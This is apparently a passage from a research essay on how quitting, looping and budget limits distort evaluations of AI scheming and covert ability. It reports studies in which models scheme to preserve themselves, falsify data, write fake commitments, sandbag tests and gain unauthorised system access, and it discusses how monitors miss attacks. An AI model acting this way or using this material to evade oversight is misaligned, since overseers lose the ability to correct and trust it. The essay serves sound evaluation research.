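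Bova and colleagues didn't model lost runs, but the theory extends easily to cover them. When successes are rare, losing three quarters of the runs cuts the detection rate to about a quarter of what it would otherwise be. If the most serious covert plans take the most steps, they will also lose the most runs, as in the second illustration. These numbers are only illustrative, and Bova and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to infer detection rates from real evaluations.

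The theory also assumes that an unchanged test keeps giving the same result at levels earlier models had already reached. If a damaged bank statement blocked one accounting agent, the test could keep missing the covert ability in later models until someone repaired the file or a model learned to work around it.

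## Evidence from tests of covert behaviour

Evaluators seldom report how many runs reached a covert attempt, so most of the evidence on how much covert ability has been hidden by lost runs is indirect. *SHADE-Arena* (Kutasov, Sun and colleagues, June 2025) attributed agents' weak results on hidden side tasks to failures on the long main task.

Runs lost to giving up, looping or running out of budget matter in propensity tests as well as capability tests, because a run without a covert act shows restraint only if the agent reached a point where it could have acted covertly.

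### Capability tests in which agents gave up

OpenAI's February 2026 safety report on its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex includes tests of both capability and propensity. In the capability tests, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests models for scheming, instructed the model to sabotage another model by retraining it. Counting only the best of ten attempts at each task, GPT-5.3-Codex averaged 0.88 out of 1, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2 and 0.66 for GPT-5.2-Codex. In the propensity tests, GPT-5.3-Codex seldom took covert actions.

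Lost runs have little effect on a best-of-ten score, because an agent that quits nine times and does well once gets full credit. The score therefore suits claims about what a model cannot do, and Apollo noted that the gains may weaken safety arguments that rely mainly on inability. But the tasks were short and did not test whether the model could conceal the sabotage. Apollo also saw the model's reasoning degrade into repetitive loops, but did not report how many runs were affected.

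The same report describes how Irregular dealt with early stopping by resuming the run. Irregular tested GPT-5.3-Codex on hacking challenges, some of which tested whether it could evade monitoring. The agent often gave up or asked for hints, contrary to its instructions. With resuming allowed, the model averaged 53% on the evasion challenges, about the same as two earlier models. OpenAI doesn't report how many runs Irregular resumed or how many of those then succeeded. Those figures would have shown directly how much ability the early stops had hidden.

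### Not noticing or not continuing

*MISR* (Fronsdal and Lindner, 2024) tested whether agents can work out facts about themselves and their situation when those facts are useful, an ability that a scheming agent needs. Evaluators can use such tests to argue that a model is unable to scheme, as *Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness* (Phuong, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2026) did with a later set of tests.

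In many of Fronsdal and Lindner's tasks, the agent gets an ordinary job that it can do properly only after discovering an unstated sub-task. For example, it must solve a series of arithmetic problems, but its settings allow only a few messages, so it first has to find the settings file and raise the limit. The researchers varied how strongly the prompt hinted at the problem and its solution, and ran each version ten times. No model passed the hardest versions, even on its best attempt.

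Fronsdal and Lindner used two kinds of control to find out why agents scored low on the full tasks. One contained only the ordinary job, and the other told the agent to make the hidden change. Leading models completed the ordinary jobs most of the time and made the hidden change about half the time when told to. Fronsdal and Lindner concluded that the low scores came from agents not working out the hidden step.

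The controls don't fully establish this. An agent that completes the job in 90% of runs and the change in 50% would do both in about 45%, even if it always noticed the problem. The full task is also longer, so the agent has more chances to stop.

The detailed results for Claude 3.5 Sonnet contain evidence for both explanations. In one task, the agent had to change its own word filter before it could send an email. It succeeded in 49 of the 60 runs where the prompt gave some hint of a problem, and in none of the 30 runs without one. Such a hint shouldn't make an agent much more persistent, so the agent probably failed without it because it didn't notice the problem.

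The results differed on two tasks with a message limit. When the prompt hinted most plainly at how to raise the limit, the agent raised it in 43 of 60 runs but finished the job in only 19. In at least 24 runs, therefore, it completed the hidden step but failed at the ordinary work, like the accounts agent in Run 7. With vaguer hints or none, it never raised the limit. It may not have noticed the problem, or it may have run out of messages before it had explored enough, since one version allowed only five.

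Some agents may also have stopped early, but Fronsdal and Lindner did not count early stops. Their scaffold ended a run at the first message without a tool call. Their system prompt told the agent never to give up and to consider obstacles and alternatives before acting. It improved results by 5–20%, depending on the task. Some of that gain may have come from persistence, but its effect can't be separated from that of the prompt's other instructions.

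### Apollo's comparison of older and newer models

In December 2024 Apollo Research published a set of tests for in-context scheming, in which a model gets both its goal and its reason to scheme from its context. Apollo's *More capable models are better at in-context scheming* describes how newer models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI did on these tests in 2025, and compares each with an older model from the same developer.

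In one setting, Apollo told the model to achieve its goal and said that nothing else mattered. In another, Apollo stated the goal without that emphasis. For one task, which tested sandbagging, Apollo also tried giving the model no goal.

More capable models schemed more often on average, both with and without the emphasis. But some newer models schemed significantly more than the older one on some tasks and significantly less on others.

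Apollo also found that the newer models were "more proactive and rigorous" about their plans. In the most extreme run, an early version of Claude Opus 4 wrote fake legal commitments, a press release and a script meant to keep restoring its preferred settings. Apollo thought the plan would probably have failed even in this simple environment, partly because the agent had misconfigured a scheduled job. The run is evidence that the agent made a sustained attempt, but not that it had the skill to succeed.

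Apollo originally hoped that the emphatic instruction would override a model's inclinations, so that the test would measure only capability. It later concluded that capability and inclination were hard to separate. Any score above zero proves that a model can do basic scheming reasoning, but a model that scores 0.7 may just be more willing than one that scores 0.3, and not more capable.

### Whether persistence explains the rise

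Greater persistence could also raise the measured rate of scheming. Suppose an older model reaches the opportunity to scheme in half its runs and schemes in 40% of those, for an overall rate of 20%. A newer model reaches it in 90% of its runs and also schemes in 40% of those, for an overall rate of 36%. The newer model appears to scheme almost twice as often, although both models are equally likely to scheme once they reach the opportunity.

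Apollo's impression is that newer models pursue goals of all kinds more strategically, which fits this explanation. AISI's study of hacking transcripts also fits it, because the newest models rarely declared a task unsolvable or handed it back to the user.

But scheming rates have not risen steadily. Apollo Research's *Scheming research*, a list of its assessments, records that OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini scored lower than the older o1. Its *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* reports that GPT-5 deceived less often than o3. If persistence were the main cause of changes in scheming rates, these newer models would have to be less persistent than their predecessors, which seems unlikely.

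Apollo's comparison of an early version of Claude Opus 4 with the released version is more informative. When the instructions were weak or gave no goal, the released version schemed about half as often as the early one. With the emphatic instruction, the two versions' overall rates didn't differ significantly. If the only change were that the released version gave up more often, its rate should have fallen in both cases, so a change in willingness fits the results better.

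Persistence may still account for part of the average rise. To find out how much, Apollo would have to count the runs that reached the opportunity and compare what the models did there. Apollo's later tests of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max included runs with compaction. In July 2026, Apollo reported no evidence that GPT-5.6 Sol posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than the comparison models.

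### Prompts that encourage agency

Changing an agent's prompt to make it more persistent may also make it more willing to scheme. Hopman, Elstner and colleagues tested this in *Understanding when and why agents scheme* (March 2026), using four realistic scenarios that gave agents a reason to protect themselves, acquire resources or guard their goals. They ran most scenarios 100 times and counted the runs in which the agent covertly took the misaligned action.

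Without added prompts, the scheming rate was near zero for every model except Gemini 3 Pro, even with the strongest incentives. Gemini 3 Pro schemed in 3% of runs of a budgeting scenario. In those runs, it identified deleting itself as the cheapest option and falsified the data.

The researchers then added short passages that encouraged agency and goal-directedness. Passages from earlier tests, designed to provoke scheming, raised Gemini 3 Pro's scheming rate in the budgeting scenario to 91%. With such passages, Grok 4 schemed in all four scenarios, at rates of 3–20%. Passages from real products mostly had little effect, but one from the Comet browser raised Gemini 3 Pro's rate to 59%. The researchers used that combination of model and passage to test other changes.

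| Setup for Gemini 3 Pro with the Comet passage | Scheming rate |
|---|---|
| Original setup | 59% |
| Without the file-editing tool | 7% |
| Without any tools | 63% |
| Without the threat of deletion | 3% |
| With less influence over the outcome | 7% |
| With all incentives low | 1% |

The passage probably didn't work mainly by making the agent more persistent. Gemini 3 Pro cited its wording to justify the deception, and the rate fell to 3% when the threat of deletion was removed but the passage was kept. An agent that was only more persistent should have been less sensitive to the stakes.

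Evaluators who add a "keep going" prompt to a propensity test would therefore need to try the prompt in a version of the test where the agent has nothing to gain from scheming, and also report the scheming rate without the prompt.

Removing one tool also changed the result almost as much as removing the threat. An evaluator who had tested the agent only without that tool would have seen little scheming. The agent's inability to edit files can't fully explain this, because the scheming rate was highest when the agent had no tools at all. Hopman and colleagues conclude that a low scheming rate in one setup gives limited assurance that the rate will be low in similar setups.

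### Detectors that erred in both directions

Ruan and colleagues found far more scheming than Hopman and colleagues did. The models they tested schemed at rates of 22% to 32% even without a long-term goal, a hint or pressure. Part of the difference is probably because Ruan and colleagues kept only scenarios in which at least one model had schemed during development. They also counted as scheming some runs in which the agent reasoned about acting covertly but didn't.

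The model-based judge may have added to the difference. When Ruan and colleagues compared its labels with human ones, it had 83.03% accuracy, 83.03% precision (the share of flagged runs that people agreed were scheming) and 100% recall (the share of scheming runs it flagged). This combination is possible only if the judge flagged every run in the comparison, so the check doesn't show that it can recognise an honest run. People disagreed with about one in six of its labels.

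Another team rebuilt Apollo's tests and posted its results in July 2026. At first, o1 seemed to act covertly much more often when it believed it was in real use than when it believed it was under evaluation. The difference was 0.40, the strongest signal in the project. The team then read the transcripts and found a scoring error. Some scenarios began with an empty output file, which the scoring software checked after the model's first turn, when the model had only read things. The required entries were missing, so the software recorded a covert violation for the whole run, whatever the model did later.

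Of 712 affected runs, 676 were false positives. After the correction, o1's difference fell to zero and the team withdrew the finding. A similar scorer could mistake giving up for scheming, because an agent that quits before writing anything also leaves the file empty.

The team's second error caused it to miss behaviour that had occurred. In one scenario, a company was about to deploy a harmful AI system alongside the model being tested. The detector found covert action in 12% of Claude Opus 4.6's runs, which made the model look almost indifferent. The team then built a classifier that also recorded open objections, and it showed that Claude had responded in all 60 runs, objecting openly in 88% of them. The team had been about to drop another model, MiniMax-M3, as inactive, but the classifier found a response in 79% of that model's runs in the same scenario.

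The detector had measured covert action correctly, but the team had taken a low rate to mean that the models did nothing. In the accounts test, an agent that reports the October opportunity to its supervisor has noticed it and declined to exploit it. Evaluators who grouped that agent with one that quit in March would not be able to tell which agent was unwilling to exploit the opportunity and which had quit before reaching it.

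The classifier matched human labels on all 35 transcripts that the team had set aside to check it, though only one person had labelled them. The results are incomplete because the team dropped runs that timed out. In the harmful-deployment scenario, that left only 11 runs for DeepSeek-R1, ten of which contained a response. If there were originally 60 runs, as there were for Claude, the true rate could be anywhere from 17% to 98%.

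Open responses can also show that an agent reached the point where it could have acted covertly. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) ran 12 models 20 times each through a scenario in which an agent objects to an experiment at an AI company. Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered covertly in 11 runs and openly in eight. Kimi K2.6 acted covertly once, and the other ten models never did.

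Claude Opus 4.6 was one of those ten, but it intervened openly in 13 of its 20 runs. It had not given up before it could act in those 13, so early stopping can't explain the absence of covert sabotage in them. Finding no covert sabotage in 20 runs is still weak evidence about how the model behaves elsewhere. The upper 95% limit on the covert rate is about 14%, and Lynch and colleagues warn that a low rate may mean only that they didn't find the version of the scenario most likely to provoke that model.

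### Short tests and missing controls

Many of these tests are too short to show what happens to covert plans in long runs. The rebuilt Apollo tests allowed up to 20 turns, and the sabotage tasks for GPT-5.3-Codex were also short. Ruan and colleagues leave longer tasks and memory that lasts between sessions to future work. An agent in a short test has little opportunity to exhaust a large budget, lose its plan when its context is summarised or drift from its goal after hundreds of routine steps. These failures could still be common in long scheming tests.

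Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* reports that in July 2025 AISI criticised many scheming tests for relying on anecdotes and lacking hypotheses and control conditions. A control for persistence would give agents the same job without the covert aim and count how many reached the point where they would have had the opportunity to act covertly.

In *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, Kirk, Souly and colleagues started four Claude models partway through runs in which sabotage was already under way, to see whether they would continue it. The models therefore didn't have to reach the opportunity for sabotage themselves. But the test measures propensity, so if a model declines to continue, evaluators still don't know whether it could have carried out the sabotage from the beginning.

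## What a failed test supports about the ability to scheme

If a model never succeeds at acting covertly in a test, its developer needs four premises to conclude that it can't scheme. In the list below, C is an ability that harmful scheming would require, such as evading a monitor.

1. A model can cause serious harm by scheming in this deployment only if it has C.
2. A model with C would pass this test if it performed at its full ability.
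3. The evaluators brought out the model's full ability.
4. The model failed.

If all four are true, the model can't cause serious harm by scheming in this deployment. If any is false, that conclusion doesn't follow, even if the model scored zero in every run.

Balesni and colleagues say that to support such premises, developers need a complete list of the abilities that could lead to harm, and tasks that cover every ability on it. Alternatively, developers need evidence that a model that fails the existing tasks would also fail the missing ones. The tasks must also resemble the deployment closely enough for the results to carry over, which is hard for work that takes a long time or involves many people. There is no agreed procedure for checking that the list is complete.

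The first premise also has a gap, because a model that can't devise a scheme might still carry one out if a malicious person trained it to, for example by teaching it to insert security flaws into code under certain conditions. A developer would need separate evidence against this, such as proof that nobody tampered with the training data.

Lost runs mostly undermine the premises about measurement and elicitation.

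| What happens in the accounts test | Premise it undermines | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The agent quits or refuses with budget left | Elicitation | A different prompt or scaffold might have kept it working |
| The agent loops on the unreadable statement | Measurement | The score depended on getting past a damaged file |
| The token limit stops steady work | Elicitation | A larger budget might have let the agent reach October |
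| A content filter crashes the run | Measurement | Any model would have scored zero |
| A summary omits the second aim | Elicitation | Better memory might have preserved it |
| The covert act works, but a ledger total is wrong | Failure | The agent showed the ability, and the grader ignored it |

By contrast, a run like Run 6, in which the reviewer catches the covert act, leaves all four premises intact.

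### Documenting elicitation

*Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out how a developer could support the elicitation premise. The template is for arguing that a model can't give dangerous help with cyberattacks, but the same steps suit a scheming test. At the most demanding standard, evaluators keep improving the prompts, scaffold and training on practice tasks until they see no more spurious failures and further work brings little gain. They then document the process and give independent reviewers the transcripts of individual runs.

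By this standard, evaluators haven't finished if their agent still quits practice tasks because of problems that a better prompt would fix. Reviewers can check the transcripts for such cases.

Goemans and colleagues treat sandbagging as a separate problem. One proposed remedy is to train the model on examples of good performance and then test it on similar tasks it hasn't seen. Balesni and colleagues explain that this is less reliable for agents that take many steps, because the agent's own earlier actions become part of what it reads and its situation drifts away from the training examples. A capable model might notice the difference and underperform again. The examples can also teach the wrong method. A model trained to solve physics problems with algebra may stop running simulations, even if it was better at simulations.

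Balesni and colleagues also suggest comparing successive models, since a larger model that unexpectedly does worse may be sandbagging. But a new model that gives up more often would also do worse on a long test, so evaluators would have to read its runs to find the cause.

METR's 2024 evaluation of OpenAI's first reasoning models shows why evaluators should be cautious about what they conclude when elicitation is unfinished. METR had access to an early version of o1-preview for two weeks and a later one for less than a week. In a basic scaffold, o1-preview did worse than existing public models. After METR adapted the scaffold, the model did about as well as the best of them, Claude 3.5 Sonnet. According to OpenAI's system card for the models (2024), METR found that only a small proportion of the remaining failures seemed to reflect fundamental limits.

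METR reported that the models had not exceeded the best public model, but that it "could not confidently upper-bound their capabilities". The scores alone would have supported a more reassuring statement, but a small amount of work had already raised them substantially, and METR had no reason to think that more work wouldn't raise them further.

The same system card contains a more confident judgement from Apollo Research, which believed that o1-preview could not scheme in ways that would lead to catastrophic harm. Apollo called this belief subjective and said its tests weren't designed to rule out such scheming. It had also used basic agents and made only modest efforts to elicit the model's abilities. Its judgement therefore depended heavily on its general impression of the model.

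### An external review of Google DeepMind's argument

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, April 2026) examines Google DeepMind's published argument that Gemini 2.5 Pro was unable to scheme. The six reviewers spent about four person-months on it. According to the reviewers, DeepMind claimed that a misaligned model could cause severe harm inside the company only if it had both stealth at the level of the most skilled humans and situational awareness, a basic understanding of its own circumstances. DeepMind then used five stealth tests and eleven awareness tests to argue that the model lacked what it would need.

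For each claim, the reviewers asked whether the test results would be more likely if the claim were true than if it were false.

| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks top human-level stealth that would matter in deployment | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably discover and remove hidden constraints in DeepMind's tasks | Moderate |
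| It lacks basic situational awareness that would matter in deployment | Weak |

The failed tests supported the deployment claims only weakly, partly because the model could have failed for reasons other than lacking the ability being tested. In nine of the eleven awareness tests, the model had to realise that it couldn't finish a job without changing a configuration file, much as in Fronsdal and Lindner's tasks. Barrett and colleagues point out that a model with situational awareness could still fail if it lacked persistence, skill with tools or problem-solving ability. The main long stealth task had a similar weakness, because poor planning or exploration would also cause failure. The reviewers gave more weight to two tests of concealment itself. In one, the model had to cover its tracks, and in the other it had to word prohibited content so that a monitor would miss it.

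The accounts test shows how much lost runs can weaken this kind of evidence. Suppose a model with the covert ability succeeds in 30% of its attempts, and a model without it never succeeds. If every run reaches an attempt, the model without the ability is about 35 times as likely as the other to have no successes in ten runs. If only one run in ten reaches an attempt, it is about 1.4 times as likely, so the result barely distinguishes them.

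Barrett and colleagues didn't publish numbers of this kind because they thought the estimates would be too subjective. They gave their verdicts as expert opinions about a published argument and did not rerun any tests.

They also objected to how DeepMind handled sandbagging. DeepMind acknowledged the possibility but, according to the review, gave no argument against it and took no steps to reduce it. The reviewers considered this circular, because a model with some strategic awareness could deliberately fail the tests meant to detect it. Their logic is sound, but it applies to almost any behavioural test of such abilities, and they offer no evidence that Gemini 2.5 Pro underperformed.

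Their objection about the system's boundaries matters more for lost runs. They could not tell whether DeepMind's claim covered only the model or also its scaffold, memory and tools. They also could not tell how many copies would run or what would happen after an update. The stealth tests mainly examined the model in isolation, and most of the awareness tests lasted a single session. A deployed agent could have a scaffold that keeps it working and memory that accumulates information across sessions, so it might get past the points where the tested agent failed.

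The reviewers also challenged the premise that severe harm requires exceptional stealth. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after deploying faulty code that sent over four million orders in 45 minutes. Both cases show that ordinary controls can miss a single change that causes enormous damage. Because they were accidents, they don't show that a model could plan such a change and get it accepted.

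The reviewers held DeepMind's argument to a demanding standard. They deliberately tried to show that the system was unsafe, to counter developers' bias in assessing their own models. They judged the argument as if it supported a deployment decision, although they couldn't establish whether DeepMind had used it for one. They noted that safety-critical industries may require failure probabilities of around one in a billion, which no scheming test could demonstrate from behaviour alone, even if every run reached an attempt. The reviewers praised DeepMind for being unusually open, and DeepMind had itself listed several of the weaknesses, including poor elicitation and the possibility that scaffolds would improve.

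### Does scheming itself require persistence?

One could argue that persistence is part of an agent's covert ability, so giving up and looping show a limit of that ability rather than hide it. Balesni and colleagues' examples of scheming include sabotaging safety research and poisoning a later model's training data. An agent with such a plan might have to behave well for months, remember what it had told people and find ways around unexpected obstacles. An agent that quits after three months of bookkeeping, or reopens one file until its budget runs out, doesn't seem able to do that.

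On this view, evaluators who repair the damaged file or tell the agent to continue give it help that a real schemer wouldn't have. Mistakes can also be worse for a schemer, because a failed covert act may expose the whole plan, whereas an honest agent can try again after an error. Runs 1 and 2 of the accounts test would then be evidence of inability, and the evaluators would be right to score them as failures.

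METR used a similar argument in its November 2025 report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. It thought the model's unreliability made sophisticated sabotage of its tests much less likely. The model could reach 80% reliability only on tasks that take a human up to about half an hour. METR also expected agents developed in the six months after the report to be far too unreliable to survive outside their developer's control while avoiding the police and fraud investigators.

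The reply is convincing for schemes like that one, where an agent must work for a long time with nobody to restart it, but many covert acts need far less persistence.

Some opportunities to scheme require only a short period of work. Balesni and colleagues imagine an agent that prepares training data for a model that will process invoices. The agent replaces a few cryptocurrency addresses with its own so that the finished model will misdirect payments. The account details stay in the agent's logs, where later copies of the agent may find them, so the plan doesn't depend on one agent working for a long time. In the accounts example, a bookkeeper might give the agent October's accounts as a separate job, or tell it to continue whenever it stops. The bookkeeper would then supply the persistence that the agent lacked in the test.

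A company may also run many copies of an agent. Suppose the agent makes a covert attempt in only 1% of its jobs, and the reviewer misses 30% of attempts and catches the rest. Over 1,000 jobs, at least one attempt is almost certain. The first has a 30% chance of success, the same as for an agent that makes an attempt in every job, because the runs that ended early gave the reviewer nothing to catch. Giving up therefore delays the first attempt but doesn't make it less likely to succeed. This assumes that the runs are independent. If the same damaged file stops every copy, running more copies won't make an attempt more likely.

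Barrett and colleagues also raise the concern that copies of a model, each with limited access to a company's systems, may together have nearly as much access as an administrator. Copies that could communicate, directly or through shared files, might carry out a plan that no single copy could. The reviewers don't claim that current models can do this, but they recommend testing for it as deployments grow.

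Deployed agents are also likely to become more persistent after the test. Barrett and colleagues note that developers work to improve planning and situational awareness between safety assessments because these abilities make AI products more useful. Developers improve persistence for the same reason. METR's experience with o1-preview shows that such improvements can come quickly, while a safety case may have to remain valid for much longer. The example safety case by Balesni and colleagues covers a one-year deployment.

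Frequent quitting also doesn't mean that a model is generally weak. *Anthropic Denies Claude Sabotages Work* (Kowalski, 2026) reports that, according to Anthropic's system card, Claude Mythos 5.2 quit without running an experiment in 63% of research tests. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes the same model as the most powerful in the world. The 63% figure doesn't show why the model stopped or whether it would have done the research well, but a highly capable model can evidently stop early in most runs of a test.

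A failure to persist is evidence only that this agent, in this scaffold, is unlikely to complete a long scheme without help. It is weak evidence about whether the agent could carry out a covert act that takes a few steps while someone else keeps the job going. Evaluators can cover both cases by running the full test without help, running a second test that starts at the covert opportunity, and reporting the two results separately.

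### When a negative result stands

A failed test is strong evidence of inability when lost runs can't explain the failure. The table lists five findings that together would make the evidence strong, and the questions each one leaves open.

| Finding | Explanation it makes unlikely | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Scores stay flat as the token budget grows | The budget was too small | The agent may have used the extra tokens to loop |
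| Many runs reach a covert attempt | The runs ended too early | The attempts may come mostly from easy scenarios |
| The agent fails at the covert step itself | It failed at the routine work | It may have failed on purpose |
| The agent completes harmless tasks of the same length | It can't sustain long work | It may object only to the covert aim |
| The result is far below the level that would be dangerous | A modest later improvement would change the conclusion | Ability may jump suddenly |

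For the harmless comparison, evaluators could replace the covert opportunity in October with an honest task that takes as many steps and is about as hard to notice, such as correcting a payment entered in two different systems. Suppose the agent completes the honest task in 45 of 50 runs. In the covert version, it also makes an attempt in 45 of 50 runs, but the reviewer catches every one. Poor persistence can't explain that difference, so the agent probably lacks the skill to avoid the reviewer, unless it is deliberately getting caught.

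In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR applied some of these checks to general software skills. It allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, the most it had ever used, and found only modest gains beyond 5 million. Some models' scores rose slightly near the end of the budget because the scaffold reminded them to submit their work before they ran out of tokens. Without that reminder, a few usable answers would have counted as failures.

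METR also tried other scaffolds. In OpenAI's Codex scaffold, the model's estimated time horizon was under an hour, compared with 2 hours 42 minutes in METR's. An evaluator who had used only the developer's scaffold would have reported less than half the time horizon that METR found.

A test must also leave room for a stronger model to score higher. To check this, METR calculated the score of an imaginary agent that matched the best real agent's result on each task. Its time horizon was about 10 hours, so higher scores were possible. METR warned that this figure overestimates any real agent's time horizon, because it is based on the luckiest result on each task.

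Some of the evidence had to come from OpenAI, which told METR that it had shared any known technique or internal tool that would drastically improve performance. METR did not verify this independently. Outside evaluators usually can't check such statements, so their claims about elicitation depend partly on the developer's honesty.

To allow for later improvement, METR projected OpenAI's progress over the next six months. It assumed the company might already have had a similar model 60 days before the release, and used the upper end of its projections. This gave a time horizon of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. METR then adopted 20 hours as a more cautious limit, and judged that even agents at that level would be unlikely to pose the catastrophic risks it was considering.

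In June 2026, shortly after the six months ended, METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol was within the 20-hour limit only when METR counted cheating as failure.

Evaluators have no comparable trend for covert skill, so they need a clear rule for when to stop relying on a negative result. Barrett and colleagues report that DeepMind meant its argument to cover the model's immediate successors within four months, but did not tie this to any measurable condition. They recommend a new assessment after a model update, a jump in ability or a change in how a company uses the model. If a result depends on agents giving up, a new scaffold or a marked drop in how often agents stop early should also prompt a new test.

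### How developers argue in 2026

Balesni and colleagues anticipated in 2024 that inability arguments would become harder to make. They imagined an agent that could do research-engineering tasks lasting six to eight hours, and expected developers to have such agents by early 2026. In their example, the developer can't argue that the agent is unable to scheme, because it does well on most tests of basic scheming. The developer also can't argue that the agent is unable to cause harm, because it succeeds in about half of its attempts when instructed to poison the data. The safety case must then rely mainly on control measures, such as monitoring and human review.

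Anthropic's recent reports still use inability as one argument among several. Its *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, made three main claims, about what to expect given earlier models and training methods, the results of an alignment assessment, and the model's inability to undermine that assessment. The first reason it gave for that inability was the model's limited reliability on complex tasks, a version of the argument that scheming needs persistence. Anthropic's broader risk report from the same month has the same structure.

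Yet SmarterX reports that Anthropic also found Opus 4.6 significantly better than earlier models at completing suspicious side tasks without attracting attention. An agent may be skilled at short covert acts and unreliable over long ones, so both findings can be true. In that case, limited reliability is reassuring only if undermining the assessment would take a long, complicated effort.

METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) found that Anthropic had generally presented its evidence clearly, though some parts needed more analysis. According to a machine-written summary by PulseAugur, METR considered the risk low but worried that the model's awareness of being tested might weaken the alignment assessment.

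By April, Anthropic was describing covert ability more specifically. Its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview lists opaque reasoning, secret keeping, and careful and decisive action among the relevant capabilities. These are closer to what a covert step requires than general reliability is. Balesni and colleagues similarly distinguish schemes that a model has to reason through in plain text from schemes that it can disguise or plan without visible reasoning. A monitor has a good chance of catching a model that can scheme only in plain text.

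Anthropic had also changed its general policy to put less emphasis on ruling capabilities in or out and more on assessing overall risk, according to *Section 2*, a third-party summary of part of the Mythos Preview system card. Anthropic's August 2026 *Risk Report* follows this approach. Its first claim is that models are "unlikely to have strong covert capabilities", and seven further claims cover topics such as misalignment, safeguards and deliberate tampering. The first limitation it lists is that covert capabilities might be stronger than Anthropic believes.

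METR reviewed the misalignment section of Anthropic's Risk Report in October. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) describes the work as relatively lightweight and based only on the report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review's publication, though it removed nothing. The reviewers had no transcripts, so they couldn't check for themselves how many test runs had got as far as a covert attempt.

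Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, raised the assessed risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment from very low to low, for reasons outside the company's capability tests. Anthropic attributed the change to greater uncertainty after incidents in cybersecurity evaluations. Its *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real systems. The evaluators had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed one of the four incidents. Evaluators can thus be wrong about the system they are testing and discover the error only months later.

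Newer models also make sandbagging harder to rule out. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that in 43% of its audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2, Anthropic found signs that the model internally treated the situation as a test and let this affect a substantive choice, compared with 35% for Mythos 5.1. Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. The audits measured conduct, not maximum ability, so 43% is not a rate of sandbagging. But a developer who wants to claim that its tests drew out a model's full ability now has to explain why a model that often recognises tests would still do its best in them.

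Arguments that a model is unable to scheme still support narrow claims, such as that it can't yet keep a particular kind of secret or plan without visible reasoning. For the strongest models, they no longer seem enough to be the main reason to believe a deployment is safe. Anthropic uses them in its reports as one argument among several, and the DeepMind review found only weak support for the broader claims about deployment.

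Lost runs are also a problem when a developer relies on control measures instead. In the example by Balesni and colleagues, the automated monitor misses 1% of attacks and human reviewers miss 0.5% of those it flags, so about 1.5% go undetected. The developer then halves this to 0.75%, because the agent's own mistakes cause half of the undetected attacks to fail. If those mistakes are early stops and loops that the next scaffold prevents, the share of attacks that succeed undetected returns to 1.5%, even though the monitor and the reviewers are as good as before.
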